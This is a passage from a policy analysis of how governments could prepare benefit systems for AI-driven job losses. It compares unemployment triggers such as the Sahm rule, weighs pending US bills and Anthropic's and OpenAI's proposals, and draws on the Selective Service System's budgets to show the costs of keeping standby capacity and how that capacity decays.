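In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending direct payments to households when unemployment rises quickly from a low level, before it becomes high. Her trigger, the Sahm rule, is met when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months.

Suppose unemployment has been steady at 4.0% and then starts to rise by 0.1 points a month. The Sahm rule triggers in month 6, when the three-month average reaches 4.5%, 0.5 points above where it started. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a Senate bill of October 2026 that would extend benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, which would happen in month 45. If unemployment rises by 0.5 points a month instead, the Sahm rule triggers in month 2 and unemployment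 reaches the bill's threshold in month 9.

The table adds the 6.5% trigger from Extended Benefits and a 5.5% version proposed in the U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*. Both use three-month averages.

| Trigger | Rise of 0.1 points a month | Rise of 0.5 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule | Month 6, at 4.6% | Month 2, at 5.0% |
| 5.5% average | Month 16, at 5.6% | Month 4, at 6.0% |
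| 6.5% average | Month 26, at 6.6% | Month 6, at 7.0% |
| 8.5% in one month | Month 45, at 8.5% | Month 9, at 8.5% |

In practice each trigger would fire a few weeks later, because the government publishes the rate early in the following month.

In the slow case, a government that began a hurried seven-month build when the Sahm rule was triggered would finish in month 13, with unemployment at 5.3%, so standby capacity would make little difference. In the fast case, the same build would finish in month 9, after unemployment had more than doubled. A government with a tested system could have started paying about six months earlier.

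The sensitive Sahm rule could also start an agency's preparations, and a stricter threshold could release the money. A false alarm would do little harm if it only led the agency to update the bank details it holds, run a trial payment and recall trained staff. Under this arrangement, the agency would have seven months to prepare in the fast case and more than three years in the slow one.

The Sahm rule misses a very slow rise in unemployment. If the rate climbs by 0.03 points a month, it goes from 4.0% to 7.6% in ten years, but the three-month average is never more than 0.36 points above its low for the past year, so the rule never fires. A threshold set on the level of unemployment would eventually catch this rise, which is a good reason to use both kinds of trigger.

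The Sahm rule can also give false alarms. In July 2024 it crossed its threshold and no recession followed, partly because immigrants and others were joining the workforce faster than employers were hiring. False alarms are much more common if each state uses its own rate. In simulations by Chodorow-Reich and colleagues, after a national Sahm rule was triggered, state unemployment rose by at least one percentage point over the next six months in about half of cases and never fell. After state-level rules were triggered, state unemployment often stayed flat or fell, partly because early state figures are unreliable, so they prefer a national trigger. But if AI hits a few cities with many office jobs, the rise in unemployment could be hard to see in the national rate, and a government would have to use noisier data to detect it.

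### Losses that the unemployment rate leaves out

People who give up looking for work drop out of the unemployment rate, and cuts in hours or pay never enter it. A change in how many people look for work can therefore offset, in the unemployment rate, a change in jobs large enough to set off a trigger. The American workforce shrank by 1 million in the year to November 2026. If all of those people had stayed in it but been unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6% instead of 4.0%, a gap larger than the rise that triggers the Sahm rule. Many of them left for reasons unrelated to the job market, so the true effect is smaller.

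Economists forecast 6% unemployment in 2030 if AI progress is very rapid, which would not set off either the 6.5% or the 8.5% trigger. The Sahm rule would be borderline, because a rise from 4% to 6% over four years averages 0.5 points a year.

Benefit claims are an even worse guide. NELP's *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up With the Rise in Unemployment* (2026) reports that the number of unemployed Americans rose from 6.87 million in January 2025 to 7.57 million in February 2026, while the number receiving state benefits stayed at about 1.85 million. In Florida, unemployment rose from 3.4% to 4.3% during 2025, but the number of recipients fell by 12.8%. Florida therefore moved further from the mandatory Extended Benefits trigger as its job market worsened. Unemployment also rose in Oregon and Massachusetts, but there the number of recipients grew by 17.9% and 13.5%.

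NELP largely blames state rules, such as Florida's 12-week limit. Equitable Growth adds that nearly three-quarters of potentially eligible unemployed people do not apply, according to 2022 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The hiring slowdown also matters, because people who were never hired have no past job on which to base a claim. ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026) reports that new claims fell to 181,000 in the last week of November 2026, the lowest since May 1969. Thanksgiving makes that week's figure unreliable, but weekly claims had not exceeded 230,000 all year.

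One alternative is the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs. It falls when people lose work and stop looking, and retirements hardly affect it. But it would miss pay cuts and most first-time job seekers, and it moves slowly. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues suggest combining unemployment with state data on vacancies, which could pick up a hiring freeze before anyone lost a job.

### What the data can show, and how soon

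Several sources could support a trigger or explain why it fired. The fastest ones reveal the least about AI.

| Source | What it measures | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly benefit claims | New applications for UI | Five days after the week ends | People who do not qualify or do not apply |
| Household survey | Jobs, job search and hours | About three weeks after the survey week | Small groups, such as one occupation in one state |
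| Private payroll records | Jobs and pay by age and occupation | Weeks to months, when the company shares them | Self-employed people and other companies' clients |
| State wage records | Each worker's employer and earnings | Months, after quarterly reports | Occupation |
| Mass-layoff notices | Planned closures and large layoffs | Usually 60 days before the job ends | Small layoffs and hiring freezes |
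| Census survey of firms | Whether firms use AI | Every two weeks | Which jobs change as a result |
| AI companies' usage data | Tasks people give to AI systems | When the company publishes | Whether anyone lost work |

Layoff notices are the only source in the table that comes before the job loss. Anthropic's usage reports, which classify the tasks people use its Claude models for, could in principle come earlier, but heavy use may mean either that workers are getting more done or that employers need fewer of them.

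The most obvious gap is the lack of job titles in wage records. Employers already report each worker's pay, and adding a job title would let agencies see which occupations are shrinking. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, urged Congress to make this change, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). She also asked for surveys of AI use to be linked to data on firms' hiring and wages, which would show whether firms that adopt AI go on to hire fewer people.

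The official surveys that triggers rely on have weakened. About nine in ten households in the sample answered the monthly household survey in the early 2010s, but fewer than seven in ten did by 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' budget stayed at about $700m a year from 2023 to 2025, so it shrank after inflation. In October 2025 a government shutdown stopped the household survey, and the bureau never published an unemployment rate for that month. A law that relies on a three-month average should specify what happens when a month is missing.

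Political pressure is another risk. President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report. Politicians have more reason to try to influence a statistic if it automatically releases billions of dollars, so a trigger needs a published formula and an agency that ministers cannot easily overrule.

### Bills to measure AI's effects

The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill from two Republicans and two Democrats, aims to improve the data. Agencies would have a year to add or improve questions about AI in five federal surveys, including the household survey. The Labor Department would collect anonymised usage data from AI companies that volunteered it, and publish statistics at least every six months. The Census Bureau would track moves between at least 15 occupations, but would have to publish data for only one quarter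 a year. These data would arrive too slowly to trigger payments, but they would help to explain a shock detected through another statistic.

The department would also forecast a range for employment in at least 15 occupations over two, four and eight years, and later score its accuracy. The forecasts must leave out recessions, wars and pandemics, which makes them easier to score. But much of the harm from past automation came during recessions, so the forecasts would exclude the scenario in which standby capacity would be most useful.

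The bill authorises $53.5m over five years, or $10.7m a year, which Congress would still have to appropriate. It includes no extra money for the new survey questions, so agencies would have to fund them from existing budgets. In the earlier formula, responding one month sooner is worth p × f × h a year. With a 3% yearly chance of an AI shock (p) and a fit of 0.5 (f), that is $30m if a month's delay does $2bn of harm (h), and $7.5m if it does $0.5bn. The annual cost lies between the two, so the bill would be reasonable value if it brought a response forward by about a month.

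Under another part of the bill, employers giving notice of a mass layoff would have to say whether AI was a "substantial factor", what kind of AI it was, and what percentage of the job losses it caused. A good-faith estimate would be enough. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, also before Congress, would require large employers to report regularly, including on vacancies they left unfilled because of AI. These reports would cover reduced hiring, which layoff notices miss.

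New York's legislature passed a bill of this kind in June 2026. It would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). The governor had not signed it by late August, when its sponsors held an event to urge her to do so (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Annual reports would be useful to researchers but far too slow to serve as a trigger.

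### Whether a trigger should identify AI as the cause

One reason to want a trigger that responds only to AI is that governments already have programmes for recessions, however imperfect. A tax on AI companies would also be easier to defend if the money went to people harmed by AI, and retraining works better when officials know which jobs are unlikely to return.

The available measures are not reliable enough to serve as triggers. The monthly count of layoffs that companies blame on AI is so erratic that a trigger set at 10,000 would have been on in May 2026, off in October and on again in November, while overall unemployment barely moved.

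Employers would also answer differently if their answer had consequences. They would name AI freely if doing so got laid-off staff a better benefit at no cost to the firm, but would blame weak demand if naming AI brought a tax or a duty to retrain people. The PREPARE Act asks only for an honest estimate. That is suitable for a statistic when no money depends on it, but inspectors would have trouble proving that an estimate was false.

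Even an honest employer may not know that AI led to its layoffs. If an insurer buys an AI claims system and cancels its contract with a call centre, which then lays off 200 people, the call centre would report a lost customer as the reason. A layoff notice would be even less likely to show AI's role if the workers lost their jobs because a rival firm used AI to cut its prices.

The PREPARE Act would commission a study of how to decide who counts as displaced by AI, including what evidence to require, whether groups of workers could petition together, and whether to grant preliminary approval before a final decision. The study would draw on trade adjustment assistance, a programme for workers who lost jobs to imports. Preliminary approval would shorten the wait, but the government would have to recover money from people who were ultimately found ineligible, as American states tried to do after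 2020.

A trigger based on the gap between occupations exposed to AI and other occupations would not rely on employers' explanations. But the gap can open because other occupations are booming, and unstable exposure scores would make it hard to decide which occupations to compare. A 15% threshold on the payroll measure used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues would already have activated the trigger, in a year with little sign of mass displacement.

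The trigger, like the legal condition for a standby power, should therefore respond to lost work or income from any cause. Evidence about the cause becomes useful some months later, when the government must decide what to do for people still out of work. If their occupations are recovering, the payments can end under the usual rule. If not, a look-back like the one in Extended Benefits would cut people off just as it became clear that their jobs were not coming back. The government would need to replace the look-back with a limit on how long each person can claim, and help people move into other work.

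## What budgets show about upkeep, decay and speed

A trigger is useful only if the system it switches on still works, and maintaining that system costs money every year. Governments rarely publish what they spend on standby emergency systems, because the spending usually sits inside a larger agency's budget. One exception is the US Selective Service System, which would run any future military draft. The United States last used the draft in 1973. The agency keeps a register of men aged 18 to 25 and trains volunteers to hear their claims for exemption, but it cannot conscript anyone unless Congress passes a new law.

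The agency pays no benefits, but much of its work resembles that of a benefits office. It keeps a list of people up to date, prepares to decide who is exempt, and must be able to do both quickly for the whole country.

### The price of a saved day

GAO's *DOD Should Reevaluate Requirements for the Selective Service System* (2012) gives the Selective Service's estimates of how much longer a draft would take if Congress shrank or closed the agency.

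| Option | What remains | Yearly budget | Days to first conscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full standby | Register, 130 civilian staff, 175 part-time reserve officers, 56 part-time state directors, 11,000 volunteer board members | $24.4m | 285 |
| Register only | Register and 93 civilian staff | $17.8m | 830 |
| No agency | Nothing | $0 | 920 |

Running the draft would cost a further $465m, mostly to hire staff for local offices and boards. Keeping the agency fully ready for a year therefore costs about 5% as much as using it would.

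The differences between the rows show what each part costs. The register costs $17.8m a year and saves 90 days, or about $198,000 a year for each day saved. The extra staff, officers and boards cost $6.6m a year and save 545 days, or about $12,000 a year for each day saved. If a draft had a 1% chance of happening each year, the country would pay for 100 years of upkeep per draft on average. Each day saved in a real draft would then cost about $20m through the register and about $1.2m through the staff, officers and boards.

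These are officials' own estimates, and an agency under review has a reason to make cuts look dangerous. GAO checked the method behind the costs, but the officials admitted that they had based the times loosely on outdated mobilisation plans. The 545-day estimate also looks suspect because it almost exactly matches the 18 months that officials said they would need to rehire and train people. This suggests they assumed the rebuilding would finish before any work on the draft began, whereas a government at war would do some of both at once.

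An earlier set of estimates removed the parts in a different order. In GAO's *Selective Service* (1997), officials said that suspending registration alone would save $5.7m a year and delay the first conscripts by 24 days. Dismissing the boards and more staff as well would save another $5.6m a year and add 157 days. Keeping the staff and boards therefore still saved more time per dollar than keeping registration, but about seven times as much rather than the sixteen times in the later estimates. The total for the deeper cut was only 374 days, compared with 830 in the 2012 estimate, even though the 2012 agency kept its register. The 1997 version kept 305 reserve officers, which may explain part of the gap. The ranking of the parts is therefore more reliable than any single number of days.

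Bernard Rostker, who ran the agency in 1980, thinks the official figures understate the difference. In *What to Do with the Selective Service System*, he argues that a government could rebuild the register faster than officials claimed, but would need longer to appoint and train boards and arrange civilian work for conscientious objectors. He would suspend registration and keep the boards.

He has some evidence for the first claim from rebuilding the register himself. The government stopped registering men in 1975, and President Carter decided to resume in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Congress took until 27 June to approve the money, and registration took place about a month later. Men born in 1960 and 1961 filled in forms at post offices, and seasonal staff at the federal tax agency typed them into computers. GAO reported in 1997 that 87% of those men registered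 during the two-week registration period. After telephoning a sample of 378 registrants, it concluded that the records were probably about 98% accurate.

The exercise cost about $13m, less than the cost of keeping the register in 2012. However, the agency had printed forms and trained people during the months it waited for Congress, and the country was at peace. Officials told GAO they could not be confident of the same response during a war.

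The earlier advice to build a payment register before designing a benefit still holds despite these prices. A draft register has few other uses, so speed has to justify nearly all of its cost, whereas using a payment register for tax refunds would justify part of its cost. Young men also had to supply only a few personal details for the draft. A payment agency needs wage histories and bank accounts as well, and Peru took about three months longer to pay households that were not already registered.

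The finding about staff applies better here. The draft agency expected to need 18 months to replace its trained people. After furlough began, Britain's tax authority allowed up to 18 months to recruit and train investigators, although it had built the furlough software in four weeks.

Saving time on one step also doesn't help if a later step can't keep up. In 1983 GAO estimated that the army lacked the equipment, instructors and units to take in more than about half the people it would need to start training within 180 days. Registering men sooner would have sent them to camps with no room. Similarly, a benefits agency that can pay a million people in a week gains little if it takes a year to decide their disputed claims.

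### How idle capacity decays

In 1997 the agency's plans showed that it could deliver the first conscripts in 193 days, as the Defense Department required. By 2012 it estimated that it would need 285 days. Its budget had risen from $22.9m to $24.4m, but the 1997 budget was worth $31.5m in 2013 dollars, so its purchasing power had fallen by about 23%. If the officials were right, this real-terms cut of $7.1m a year added 92 days to the time the agency would need to deliver the first conscripts.

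In 1994, the Defense Department extended its deadline for receiving the first conscripts from 13 days to 193, when it expected its existing forces to be enough for most wars. GAO found in 2012 that the department had not reviewed the requirement since, so it was unclear whether the agency was underfunded or unnecessary. The department promised a review by the end of that year. *Back to the Drafting Board* (2024), from the defence think tank CNAS, still uses the 193-day standard and notes that the last public plan for national mobilisation dates from 1988.

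| Year | Budget | Full-time civilian staff | Share of eligible men registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $22.9m | 166 | 92% (1996) |
| 2012–13 | $24.4m | 130 | 92% (2010) |
| 2015 | $22.5m | 124 (target) | 88% |
| 2025 | $31.3m | 110 | 78.7% |

The 2015 budget and staffing figures come from Selective Service System's *Budget Justification 2016* (2020), and the latest registration rate from its *Annual Report to the Congress of the United States* (2026). A two-week campaign in 1980 registered a larger share of its target group than the permanent register now holds, although the campaign covered only two birth years. The rate has declined partly because in December 2020 Congress stopped requiring men to register before they could receive federal student aid, a requirement that had pushed many of them to sign up.

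In its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), the Selective Service System requested $32.3m for 2027, the same as it received for 2026. Consumer prices have risen by roughly 40% since 2013, so it would need about $34m to match the buying power of the budget that GAO studied. It has also won $6m from a separate federal fund to replace its old conscription software. At the end of 2025, 10 of the 56 state director posts were vacant, including the one in Texas, which has more registered men than any other state. The agency also missed its 2025 target for completing the list of tasks essential to its mission, according to its *FY 25 Annual Performance Report and FY 27 Annual Performance Plan* (2026).

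Congress has tried to repair the register through a defence act, signed in December 2025, that requires the agency to register men automatically from other federal records, starting on 19 December 2026. Military Times' *Automatic registration for US military draft eligible men to begin in December* (2026) reports that the agency sent a draft rule to the White House on 30 March. Hasbrouck's *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for 'Automatic' Draft Registration* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew it on 23 July. Hasbrouck, who went to prison in the 1980s for organising resistance to registration, attributes the withdrawal to fear of a public backlash, but neither the agency nor the White House had explained it. COMD's *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft* (2026), a leaflet from another group of opponents, says that the agency had published no details by 27 November. New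 forms normally need two rounds of public comment lasting 90 days in total. A year has therefore been a tight schedule for linking records the government already holds, even with a legal mandate and a working agency.

Unemployment systems have decayed similarly, with much more money at stake. Evermore writes that in 2023 Congress halved the $2bn repair fund set up in 2021, and that in 2025 the Trump administration took back money that states had already received. A state that had hired programmers with the grant would have been left with half-built software. Evermore adds that a one-off payment could never have fixed the system, because upkeep is a yearly cost. National commissions recommended reforms in 1980 and 1996, and Congress adopted few of them.

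Even a programme in regular use can lapse. Since the 1960s, Trade Adjustment Assistance had offered retraining and longer income support to American workers who lost their jobs to imports. On 1 July 2022, the Labor Department lost its authority to approve petitions from new groups of workers, though people already in the programme kept their benefits. Congress had often renewed the programme as part of a bargain over trade agreements, and no such bargain was close in 2022. The lapse matters for AI because the programme's investigators had decades of practice at judging why a layoff happened, and the study proposed in the PREPARE Act would rely on that experience. It becomes harder to recover with each year without new cases.

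### Ready for the wrong emergency

Well-funded capacity can also fail if the emergency differs from the one planners expected. In 2019 an international index of health security ranked Britain second in the world. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and assumed influenza. Officials expected a flu virus to spread whatever they did, so they planned to treat the sick and manage the deaths. They had no developed plan for mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or a lockdown, and the government largely abandoned the strategy once the coronavirus arrived.

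The Inquiry criticised officials for preparing for one severe version of one disease without asking what they would do if the virus behaved differently. It did not object to preparing for influenza, which was the most likely pandemic. The cheaper parts of the plan, such as the draft legislation on registering deaths, proved useful because they did not depend on the kind of virus. In the earlier valuation formula, those parts had a high fit, while the strategy as a whole had a low one.

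The American draft has a similar problem. The standing plan is a lottery, beginning with men who turn 20 that year. But in January 2026 the agency rehearsed calling up people with special skills first, according to documents released under freedom of information law and described by Responsible Statecraft. Hasbrouck lists welders, linguists, electricians and air traffic controllers among them, and says the call-up might have covered men and women up to 45. The register holds only men aged 18 to 25 and does not record their occupations. If the exercise is a fair guide to what the armed forces would need, the register, which is the most expensive part of the agency, lists the wrong people.

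A payment register that covers only the occupations that look most exposed to AI today could go wrong in the same way. Recording every worker's job title would let a government choose the occupations later.

### Why governments cut upkeep

Voters give governments little reason to spend on preparation. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results across American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

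The 15-to-1 figure does not carry over to payment systems, which need continued upkeep. Much disaster preparedness is physical, such as raising a house above flood level, and protects against every later flood without further spending. The result about votes is more relevant, because families can see a relief cheque but not the delay that a tested system spared them. The effect may be even stronger for job losses caused by AI, because most office workers do not expect to lose their jobs, whereas people who live beside a river know they might need help.

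The draft agency's history fits this account. In late 1975 the White House cut the agency's next budget to $6.8m, from the $27.2m it had requested. Three years into this reduced state, Congressional Budget Office analysts told Congress that the country had no reliable plan for a quick mobilisation, that the agency's computers were inadequate, and that its plan for reopening local offices was out of date. In September 1979 the House still voted against resuming registration. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan changed the politics within weeks, as the pandemic later did for unemployment systems.

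Divided responsibility makes cuts easier. The Defense Department sets the requirement for conscripts but does not fund the draft agency, and CNAS found that no single office was fully responsible for making a draft work. In unemployment insurance, the federal government pays for administration while the states run the systems and take the blame for delays.

Nevertheless, Congress has never closed the draft agency in the 46 years since registration resumed. Its supporters call it cheap insurance, an argument that the Congressional Research Service's *The Selective Service System and Draft Registration* (2020) sets out alongside the objections. Rostker replies that insurance is worth buying only if it pays out when needed, and he doubts that this policy would. The agency may also have survived partly because the Defense Department uses it every day. In 2012 the department was spending about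 $370,000 a year to send recruiting leaflets with the agency's letters, and the leaflets produced some 60,000 leads. It also received free names for its marketing database, which would have cost about $3m a year to replace. These benefits have nothing to do with conscription, but they gave a powerful department a reason to defend the agency's budget.

### Exercises, live use and shared systems

Three remedies are available to a government that expects its capacity to decay.

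| Remedy | What it tests | What it can miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Decisions, responsibilities, gaps in the plan | Real volumes, and shocks the organisers did not imagine | Britain's 2016 influenza exercise |
| Small live use | Software, staff and rules with real recipients | National scale and unfamiliar groups | New Zealand's earthquake subsidies |
| Sharing a running system | Daily operation | The steps that only an emergency requires | America's 1980 draft registration |

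Exercises are the cheapest form of upkeep, and they find faults. An American mobilisation exercise in 1978, Nifty Nugget, exposed such confusion over transport that the Pentagon set up a new agency to coordinate deployments. For the CNAS study, four teams tried on paper to deliver 100,000 conscripts within 193 days, and none came close, according to Federal Times' *Social media among many barriers to bringing back a draft, report says*. CNAS recommends a large whole-government exercise at least every two years, and the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a pandemic exercise at least every three.

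However, running an exercise does not fix the faults it reveals. Britain's 2016 exercise produced 22 lessons, but by June 2020 the government had finished acting on only eight, according to the National Audit Office. Planning for a possible no-deal Brexit had taken staff away from the work. The organisers had also chosen influenza as the scenario, so the exercise could not reveal that the strategy suited only influenza. An agency preparing for AI shocks could avoid that mistake by changing the scenario each time, using examples such as sudden call-centre layoffs or a two-year fall in graduate hiring, and by keeping the scenario secret from participants.

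Making real payments on a small scale gives stronger evidence because people have to receive the money. New Zealand used its payment software this way for earthquake subsidies before 2020. But Disaster Unemployment Assistance shows that rules proven in local disasters can still fail on a national scale.

A government can test its payment system before a disaster. An agency could send $20 each to 10,000 people chosen at random from its register. The payments would total $200,000, a little over 0.1% of the $150m yearly upkeep in the earlier worked example. If 10% of them failed, the agency would know the failure rate of the whole register to within about 0.6 percentage points, and could see whether the failures clustered in particular banks, regions or age groups. The test would not show how the system copes with ten million payments in a day, but engineers can simulate that load without sending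 any money.

Sharing a system already in use is the only remedy that also protects the budget, because the system's daily users complain when it breaks. Rostker's post office plan took this approach. An older plan would have opened polling stations instead, at an estimated $23m in California alone, while using post offices cost about $13m for the whole country. The tax agency's stimulus payments in 2020 had the same advantage.

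But a borrowed system can change for reasons unrelated to the emergency. Rostker himself notes that the postal service has since shrunk and that few organisations still employ many data-entry typists. Most men now enter the draft register through another process, such as applying for a driving licence, and the share of 19-year-olds with a licence fell from 87% in 1983 to 69% in 2014. The end of the student-aid rule removed another source of names.

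An agency that shares systems therefore still needs its own small staff to check every year that its partners can do what they promised, and to practise the steps that ordinary work never involves. For a payment system, those steps include deciding unusual claims, forgiving honest mistakes and recovering stolen money. The draft agency's estimates suggest that this staff would cost far less per day saved than a separate list.

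## Proposals and bills for an AI shock

Congress created the Selective Service and funds it every year, so the agency can keep a small staff in practice for a draft that may never come. The United States has no equivalent for AI-driven job losses. Since 2025, companies, think tanks and senators have proposed many of the parts of one. Most of them argue that a government can wait until it sees jobs disappear to start paying people, but must start building the means to pay them before then.

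Bullock and Winter, who write about AI and law, argue more generally that a government should build its capacity to deal with AI now while holding back on regulation. Their argument is about safety rules for AI systems and only partly applies to benefits. A benefit designed too early can write into law a wrong guess about who will need help, just as an early safety rule can write in a wrong guess about the technology. But people who have already lost work go without support for every month that a government delays a benefit, so delaying benefits needs a stronger justification than delaying safety rules.

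### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's thresholds

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), published in June, is one of the most detailed plans. It would have the government build three things whatever happens. The first is better measurement, including a duty on AI companies to report how customers use their systems and how that affects workers. The second is a small government unit that tracks AI through the economy sector by sector, tests whether institutions could absorb a shock, and flags early signs of trouble. The third is a modern UI delivery system that can change benefits quickly and match identities across states in real time.

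Anthropic then sorts its policies into three tiers, using the unemployment rate as the main trigger. The last two columns show when each tier would begin if unemployment rose steadily from 4.0%.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures | Rise of 0.1 points a month | Rise of 0.5 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that redeploy staff | Month 10 | Month 2 |
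| 2 | About 10% | Longer UI, payments to people whom UI does not cover, rules to slow displacement | Month 60 | Month 12 |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Income support lasting years, possible new taxes and ways of sharing wealth | Month 108 | Month 22 |

The dates for Tier 3 assume a peak of 14.8%, the highest monthly unemployment rate since the modern series began in 1948. Tier 3 would begin much later if the peak were instead the 1933 rate, which economists estimate at about 25%, so a law would have to choose between the two.

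Tier 2 also has a high threshold. Monthly unemployment has reached 10% in only three periods since 1948: 1982–83, October 2009 and the spring and summer of 2020. The 6% that economists forecast for 2030 under very rapid AI progress would not reach that level. Anthropic acknowledges that pay and job quality can erode while people stay employed, and tells governments to also watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income. It sets no thresholds for these measures, so they could inform a decision to act but not trigger one.

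Some Tier 2 measures need the most preparation. "Basic needs relief" would send monthly payments to people who have used up their unemployment benefits and to new entrants who cannot find a job after a documented search. This would reach young people whom firms never hire, a group that most other plans miss. But many of them have no wage records, the weakness that criminals exploited in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) in 2020. An agency that waited for 10% unemployment before working out how to check these claims would be open to the same fraud. Anthropic's suggestion of an automatic, uniform trigger for Extended Benefits also needs early action. It is listed under Tier 2, but it would help only if Congress had passed it years earlier.

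Anthropic also proposes that benefits move towards a common floor the longer people receive them, because paying people in proportion to an old salary becomes harder to defend after several years. A floor is also more practical because state systems can add a flat sum faster than one based on each person's earnings.

The investment accounts would do little for anyone who lost a job soon. At a 5% real return, $1,000 grows to about $1,276 in five years and $2,407 in eighteen. Anthropic concedes that the accounts cannot cushion near-term displacement and wants them to start early because they need time to grow. For standby capacity, the accounts may matter more as a way to deliver emergency payments. If every working-age adult had a government-linked account with a verified identity, an agency could send money to it on the day a law allowed.

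OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took a similar approach in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), which proposed support for workers that would expand once conditions passed set thresholds. The paper describes its ideas as "early and exploratory" and offers them as a starting point for others to refine or challenge. By June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing recipients for research grants of up to $100,000, with up to $1m of credit for using its models, to develop these and related ideas.

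Both companies have an interest in the outcome, because they sell the technology that may displace workers and a credible safety net makes it easier for the public to accept rapid deployment. Anthropic's sequence also suits AI companies, since taxpayers in general would fund the earlier tiers, while levies on AI use appear only in Tier 3, as candidates for further research. Giving every household shares in AI companies would give millions of voters a stake in those companies' success. OpenAI's grants will fund some of the research on its own proposals.

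Other parts of Anthropic's plan go against its commercial interest. The company asks for reporting duties on itself, says it is ready to pay its fair share of tax, and would support Tier 2 rules that slow how quickly firms replace workers, provided they apply to every firm. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) also lists "brakes" among its policies, alongside steers, buffers and shifts. The proposals to repair delivery systems and the Extended Benefits trigger do not depend on the company's authority, because audits and academic studies had already reached the same conclusions.

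### Insurance for people displaced by AI

Other plans focus on support specifically for workers displaced by AI. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends frequent data collection, rapid-response frameworks, and work on how to design "automation adjustment assistance" that could expand as the damage grows. It proposes exploring such a programme, so research would come first. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* calls more urgently on policymakers to modernise social insurance before mass layoffs begin.

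Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, proposes two tiers of support because nobody knows how long the damage would last. The first, "AI Adjustment Insurance", would extend unemployment benefits and add retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a worse-paid job. It suits a short-lived rise in unemployment, when the aim is to move people into new work. If joblessness became widespread and lasting, the emphasis would shift to an income guarantee, with less pressure to find a job. The government could match its response to the shock without knowing the shock's form in advance. But it would need to know when to move from one tier to the other, and the two kinds of shock are hard to tell apart in the early months because unemployment rises in both.

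*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) sets out a related Brookings proposal, with costs, and presents it as affordable. The cost of any such insurance depends mainly on how many people qualify. An extra 26 weeks of benefits at $400 a week, for example, would cost $10,400 per person. Companies have blamed AI for about 5,000 layoffs a month since 2023, and covering only those workers would cost about $0.6bn a year. If AI displaced 9% of the workforce, the top of Goldman's range, about 15 million people would qualify, at a total cost of about $156bn, or $16bn a year over a decade. These terms are invented, not Litan's, and the cost would be lower because many workers would find a job before the 26 weeks ended. Even so, the 25-fold gap between the two yearly figures is a reason to be wary of any single estimate.

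Cheaper versions depend on telling workers displaced by AI apart from others who lose their jobs. The United States tried something similar with Trade Adjustment Assistance, which lawmakers created more than 60 years ago because they expected trade to displace workers. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), from the think tank Equitable Growth, concludes that the programme failed to reach many of the workers it was meant to help. This weakens the idea that early legislation is enough. Establishing the cause of a layoff would be even harder for AI than it was for imports.

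### Senator Wyden's bill

In October 2026 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act with Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren. According to Blake, it combines permanent reform, standby capacity and a programme for displaced workers.

| Part of the bill | When it would pay | What would start it |
|---|---|---|
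| Federal minimum standards for UI | All the time | Job loss |
| Jobseeker's allowance for gig workers and others outside UI | All the time | Being out of work and outside UI |
| Up to 52 weeks of UI | In a slump | Unemployment of 8.5% |
| Transition Wages, up to 26 more weeks during retraining | All the time | Losing a job to technological change |

The third row is the standby capacity. Monthly unemployment has reached 8.5% in four periods since 1948: the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, the years after 2008, and 2020. It stayed below that level in the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001. Even when unemployment reaches the threshold, the rule's 52 weeks would be less than Congress eventually provided in the slumps of the 1970s and after 2008, so Congress might still have to pass emergency extensions. The rule would also not help today's long-term unemployed, because the national rate is far below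 8.5%.

Transition Wages share a difficulty with Trade Adjustment Assistance because someone has to decide whether technology caused the job loss. Retraining support could last up to two years, according to a Roll Call report cited by Blake, so a wrong decision would matter a great deal to the worker. The bill's other parts do not depend on why someone lost a job. If the extra weeks went to anyone retraining after a long spell out of work, the agency could drop the test, but the programme would cost more.

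An earlier version of these reforms contained a different dormant benefit. The Senate Finance Committee (2023) describes a bill that would have made every state offer 26 weeks of benefits, replace 75% of wages, and pay people for their first week out of work. People outside UI, such as the self-employed and new entrants to the workforce, would have received $250 a week, plus $25 for each dependant. Federal money would have raised wage replacement to 100% during a major disaster or public health emergency.

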